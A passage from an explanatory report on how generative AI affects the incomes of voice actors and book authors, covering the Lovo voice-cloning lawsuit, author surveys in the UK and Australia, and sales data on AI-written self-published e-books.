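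Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two freelancers of this kind, sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices by subscription, in federal court in New York. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (Tushnet, 2025) summarises their allegations. Lovo's representatives approached both actors on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance services. They told Lehrman that his recordings were for internal research, and Sage that hers were "test scripts for radio ads". Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. Lehrman later heard what sounded like his voice narrating a podcast, and the actors found that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

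In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken let part of the case go ahead. Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami (2025), in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, explain that the surviving claims included breach of contract, unauthorised commercial use of a person's voice and deceiving consumers. Sage could also pursue a copyright claim over Lovo's use of her original recording. The judge rejected the claim that the clones infringed copyright, because copyright in a sound recording does not cover a new recording that imitates it. He also dismissed the claim about training Lovo's model but let the actors amend it, and they filed a new complaint three weeks later, according to the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

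The actors alleged the clones had diverted customers from them. The judge considered this enough for the consumer-protection claim to proceed, but at that stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. He did not find that any customer had switched, and no one had put a figure on the loss. The actors' fraud claim failed partly because they had not stated what their recordings were worth, as opposed to what Lovo had paid.

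A trial might have produced a figure for the actors' losses, which could have included both the fee for commercial rights that Lovo never bought and the sales the actors lost to clones of their voices. But Lovo filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026, according to the *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), and the judge paused the case the next day. The company estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026), so the actors may recover little even if they eventually win.

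The judge also observed that some customers preferred Lovo because it was cheaper and more accessible. A competitor with licensed voices could offer the same advantages. Consent rules can therefore ensure that people are paid when a company copies their voices, and still leave other voice actors with less work.

Newer lawsuits also concern the use of voices more than lost jobs. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, October 2026) reported that a California judge had refused to dismiss the radio presenter David Greene's claims about a voice in Google's NotebookLM. *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that book narrators and others are suing the two companies over the alleged use of their voices to develop AI. A narrator could win such a claim without having lost any work.

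Many disputes never become lawsuits. An Australian actor named Mortlock accused a production company of cloning his voice, SBS reports. The company denied it and argued that his contract would have allowed it anyway. The union's lawyers told him that he did not have a strong enough legal case. A count of lawsuits would miss actors in his position, whether or not they had lost income.

Dubbing actors, who replace the dialogue of foreign films and series, have mostly campaigned to prevent losses. French actors started a campaign called TouchePasMaVF ("hands off my French version") to keep human voices in dubbing. In July 2025 Mexican voice actors demonstrated in Mexico City for rules against cloning voices without consent, after the national electoral institute used an imitation of the late actor José Lavat's voice. Dubbing actors organised early because they could lose a large part of their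 income at once if a studio stopped hiring local actors. But the protests don't show how many jobs dubbing actors have already lost to AI.

### Income from AI companies

Some voice actors also earn money from the technology. *Voice actors face a reckoning in the age of AI* (O'Brien, 2024) describes Andy Magee, whose cloned voice is used for characters in video games. AI companies also hire actors to make recordings for their systems. In one month, ads for a "very well-paid" role titled "Technology Company AI Project" flooded online job boards, according to 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI*. Actors who take such work may earn an unusually large fee for helping to build a product that later competes with them.

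The form of payment matters as much as the amount, because a client who pays a one-off fee can go on using the voice for years. SAG-AFTRA has tried to set terms for this market. In October 2024 it reached an agreement with Ethovox, a company owned by voice actors that is building an AI voice model, and told members that those who licensed their voices to the company would have protection and fair pay. Crabtree-Ireland explained in a letter to members that producers of audio advertisements made with AI have to protect the voice material and delete their copies when the employment ends.

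In NAVA's 2025 survey, 60% of respondents were open to having a synthetic version of their voice made ethically. The 2026 questionnaire included a question about how much money respondents' synthetic voices had actually made in 2025. These earnings matter for estimating net loss, because someone who lost a narration job but earned more than that from licensing their voice would still count among the 21%.

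British voice actors have become less interested in deals to clone their voices. Between Voiceovers.co.uk's 2024 and 2025 reports, the share of respondents who saw a cloned voice as easy passive income fell from about 10% to 3%, and the share who wanted to avoid the technology altogether rose from 13% to 28%. About 38% would still consider it with proper controls. The agency attributes the change partly to distrust of the companies and partly to the limited income.

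## Have book authors lost income to AI?

Some book authors have very probably lost income to AI, though nobody knows how many or how much. Many authors rely on side work such as copywriting, journalism or translation. Clients can now use AI for part of this work, and authors have reported losing some of it. Authors can also lose readers to AI-written books, and sales data suggest that these books have begun to reduce what self-published genre fiction earns per title. Publishers that turn to AI could also pay lower advances and offer fewer contracts, but there is hardly any evidence on this yet.

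### What authors report

Clementine Collett, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK from February to May 2025, along with 32 literary agents and 42 other people who work in fiction publishing. Of the novelists, 39% (about 101 people) said generative AI had already reduced their income, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. A larger share, 85%, expected AI to reduce their future income, and 51% thought it likely to replace their work entirely.

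If the novelists had been a random sample, the true share would probably be between 33% and 45%. The university did not explain in its announcement how Collett recruited them, so novelists who had lost income may be over-represented, as in the Society of Authors' survey.

The announcement's example of a present loss is "loss of other work that facilitates novel writing", not lower book sales. Collett said that freelance copywriting and translation, which many authors depend on, were "rapidly drying up". A separate summary, *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025), also mentions competition from AI-generated books and from AI imitations sold under real authors' names. Some novelists described bad reviews that mixed up their characters' names, which they took as a sign that AI had written the reviews. Neither account gives the number of novelists who named each cause, so the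 39% cannot be read as the share who have lost book sales.

Collett also asked which genres were at risk. Of all respondents, 66% considered romance authors "extremely threatened", 61% said the same of thriller writers, and 60% of crime writers. They thought literary fiction was the safest. These are opinions about a threat, some of them from agents and publishers, and do not show that romance novelists have lost more income than other authors.

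A few months earlier, far fewer authors in Australia had reported a definite loss. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Macquarie University survey of Australian Society of Authors members in November and December 2024. The society sent out the survey and encouraged members to take part, and the researchers offered three $200 prizes. Of the 419 respondents, 93% were writers, including some who also illustrated. The table shows the answers to the two questions about losses.

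| | Definitely | Possibly | Unlikely | Definitely not | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had lost job opportunities due to generative AI | 7% | 18% | 31% | 21% | 23% |
| Had been asked to accept lower pay because of an assumption that they would use it | 1% | 6% | 22% | 60% | 10% |

Only about 29 people were certain they had lost opportunities, and about four were certain that someone had asked them to accept lower pay because they were expected to use AI. By contrast, 70% thought it at least possible that AI would displace their current paid work in future. The question about pay covered only cases where the client expected the author to use AI, so an author whose fee fell because the client could use AI instead could truthfully answer no.

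The gap between Collett's 39% and the Australian survey's 7% is too large to be due to chance, but the two surveys measured different things. A novelist who sells fewer books because of AI has lost income without losing a "job opportunity". The Australian respondents could also answer "possibly", and including those who did raises the share to 25%. Nearly half of the Australian respondents were emerging authors, who probably had less work to lose, while Collett surveyed only published novelists. The 39% covers more of the ways authors can lose income, but the 7% is a better guide to how many were sure of a specific loss.

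### The loss of side work

Side work matters because authors often earn more from it than from books. *Author Incomes Post Small Gains* (Publishers Weekly, 2023) reports that 56% of respondents to a 2023 Authors Guild survey said journalism, events, editing, ghostwriting, teaching and similar activities more than doubled their income. If an author earns £10,000 from books and £10,000 from copywriting, losing half the copywriting income cuts their total by a quarter, even if their book income stays the same. Royalty statements and book sales data would not show that loss.

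AI can do some of these jobs much more easily than others. A company can use it to write product descriptions, but a festival still has to invite a novelist for an interview.

In a survey of writing professionals, 45% of freelancers reported reduced demand and 40% reported reduced income. The newsletter *AI writer survey results* (2025) links both figures to AI. The respondents were not necessarily book authors, so the survey is evidence about the market in which authors look for side work, not about authors themselves. For novelists who also translate, the fall in commercial translation work supports Collett's claim.

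Comics makers seem to be in a similar position. At a policy meeting in January 2026, a participant cited research in which 12% of comics makers said they had lost work to AI and another 24% suspected they had, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026). The participant said this was usually the freelance work that supported their comics. The report does not identify the research or its sample.

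### Competition from AI-written books

The number of new e-books on Amazon rose from roughly 100,000 a month in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text, but these books had fewer readers on average. An earlier version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), mentions an author whose 456 titles had received 37 ratings in total. Books that almost nobody reads take few sales from other books, although they may make them harder to find.

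Reimers and Waldfogel also found that authors who were already publishing before the AI influx have kept up their output of books without AI text. This is some evidence that AI is not driving established authors out of the market, but their incomes could still have fallen if each book sells fewer copies.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring income because it uses sales data. It covers a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each book through an AI detector and matched the results to daily Amazon sales. In 20% of the books, the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI. These books earned only 11.3% of revenue around their launch, but their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing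 in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

Over roughly the same period, the number of books that sold in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by about 54%. Part of this fall comes from the study's design. The sample contains only books published since January 2023, so every book was new at the start, but by 2026 many had been out for a year or more, and older books usually sell less.

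The researchers avoided this problem in a second comparison, which counts each book's revenue only from pre-orders until 90 days after publication. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, average revenue fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight when books with detected AI text were excluded. Poor sales of the excluded books cannot have directly caused the declines in those seven genres.

Chakrabarty and colleagues call this pattern dilution, meaning that each book earns less as similar books crowd the market. They describe their comparisons as associational, and there are other possible explanations:

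- Demand for self-published fiction may have weakened in general. Against this, revenue for books without AI text rose 35% in the cluster of fantasy, supernatural and horror, which AI reached latest and least. But that is one cluster out of eight, and it may have become more popular for other reasons.
- The authors who avoid AI may have changed. In Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026), a summary of the study by Reimers and Waldfogel, authors with low past sales were much more likely to take up AI. If they moved out of the group without AI text, its average revenue should have risen, so this makes the fall harder to explain away.
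- Some AI books may have escaped detection. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that the accuracy of detectors varies sharply with how someone produced the text. A growing number of undetected AI books with weak sales would lower the average for supposedly human books.

The sales data are the best available evidence that AI-written books cost human authors money, but they cover only self-published fiction. In the Cambridge survey, 90% of the novelists used traditional publishers. Even if all of the roughly 26 self-published novelists had lost income, about three-quarters of the novelists who reported a loss would still have been traditionally published.

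Self-published authors have a lot to lose. Those who spent at least half their working time on writing or self-publishing typically earned $12,755 from it, according to an analysis of an early 2023 survey by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. The study of Amazon sales measures what customers spent on each book, before Amazon's share, so it cannot show how far these authors' incomes have fallen. Authors could also make up for lower revenue per book by publishing more often.

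### Advances and contracts

If publishers replaced human authors with AI, traditionally published novelists could lose both their advances and their royalties. The novelist Tracy Chevalier, responding to the Cambridge findings, worried that publishers would "almost inevitably" choose AI novels if these were cheaper to produce. Her comment is a forecast, and the published findings include no count of cancelled contracts or comparison of advances before and after ChatGPT.

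Publishers deny that they plan to replace authors. In an open letter, *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*, Sara Lloyd, who leads AI work at Pan Macmillan, called the reported losses "troubling" and said the company was looking for "authentic human voices". She said it would also support authors who choose to use AI. The letter contains no data on advances, and a publisher has an interest in reassuring its authors.

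According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found that AI had produced most of it. The cancellation suggests that publishers still reject largely AI-written books when someone exposes them. But the book had already taken a place on Hachette's list, and a human author may have missed out on a contract as a result.

Royalty figures are not much help either. In the Australian Society of Authors' 2025 survey, 42% of authors had not earned out their advance (sold enough for royalties to begin), down from 48% a year earlier. The fall may be due to a new answer for authors still waiting for their first royalty statement, which 26% chose. Without it, some of them might have said they had not earned out.

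### Unpaid training is a separate complaint

Many authors object that AI companies have copied their books to train models without paying. In the Cambridge survey, 59% of novelists said they knew this had happened to their work. In Australia, 91% of respondents thought unpaid training was unfair, and 79% would refuse permission to train on their existing work even if they were paid. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports on a survey of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees for British writers. Of those members, 96% wanted fair compensation for any use of their work in training.

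Authors' claim that AI companies owe them a licence fee for training on their books does not show that their existing income has fallen, because copying a novel into a training set does not by itself stop anyone from buying it. An author can also lose a copywriting client to ChatGPT even if no AI company has ever copied their books.

In the American case *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta for training AI on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the company in 2025 on the ground of fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. He wrote that the defence could fail if AI-written books flooded the market and replaced sales of human-written ones, but found no adequate evidence of this in the case. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their sales data as evidence of such harm. If courts accept it, lost sales could help authors win a claim about training, though showing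 that a company trained AI on their books would still not prove that they had lost sales.

### Authors' incomes were falling before ChatGPT

British authors' earnings had been falling for years before generative AI came into wide use. The ALCS has funded surveys of them since 2006, and the table gives the results reported in *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022). The figures cover earnings from self-employed writing of any kind by people who spend at least half their working time writing.

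| Survey | Median earnings | Adjusted for inflation | Earned all their income from writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | £12,330 | £17,608 | 40% |
| 2014 | £11,000 | £12,455 | no figure |
| 2018 | £10,497 | £11,329 | 28% |
| 2022 | £7,000 | £7,000 | 19% |

Median earnings fell by 60% after inflation between the first survey and the last, which closed in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Thomas and colleagues link the long decline to changes in creative work in the digital era, and the latest drop partly to the pandemic. They also found that buy-out contracts were becoming more common and advances rarer.

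The size of the fall is uncertain. The 2022 survey had a response rate of under 5% (2,759 of about 60,000 authors, according to The Bookseller's *Median earnings for authors now just £7,000*). The researchers advise caution in comparing the surveys, because different people answered each time. The Bookseller's *Write on* complained that the findings seemed detached from a publishing business that had been doing well. But publishers can do well while the typical author earns less, for instance if sales are concentrated on fewer titles.

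American surveys are less consistent. Locus' *Author Income Survey* (2019) reports that median income from writing in the Authors Guild's 2018 survey was $6,080, down 42% from 2009, but questions whether the respondents were representative of authors. By 2022, though, full-time established authors were earning $12,000 a year from books, up from $9,997 in 2018. Inflation accounted for most of that rise.

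This history makes it risky to blame AI for a fall in income since 2022. At their average rate of decline from 2006 to 2018, British authors' earnings would have fallen another 10% in three years, and at the rate between the last two surveys, they would have fallen 30%. A novelist whose income fell by a fifth between 2022 and 2025 might have lost just as much without AI. Other changes also reduce royalties, such as the shift from buying books to borrowing them, which the Authors Guild says has "profound implications" for writers.

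More recent Australian figures do not show a general collapse in income. The share of authors and illustrators who earned under A$15,000 a year from their creative practice, including freelance writing, fell from 81% to 76% in the Australian Society of Authors' 2025 survey. Some authors and illustrators may still have lost work to AI, and inflation alone moves people above a fixed threshold.

Collett could reply that the novelists reported a specific cause for their lower incomes. If a client tells an author that it now uses ChatGPT to write its newsletter, the decline since 2006 doesn't explain the loss of that work. The decline may also have made authors more vulnerable to AI, because those who earn less from books depend more on side work that AI can do. The reply is much weaker for authors who have only seen their royalties fall.
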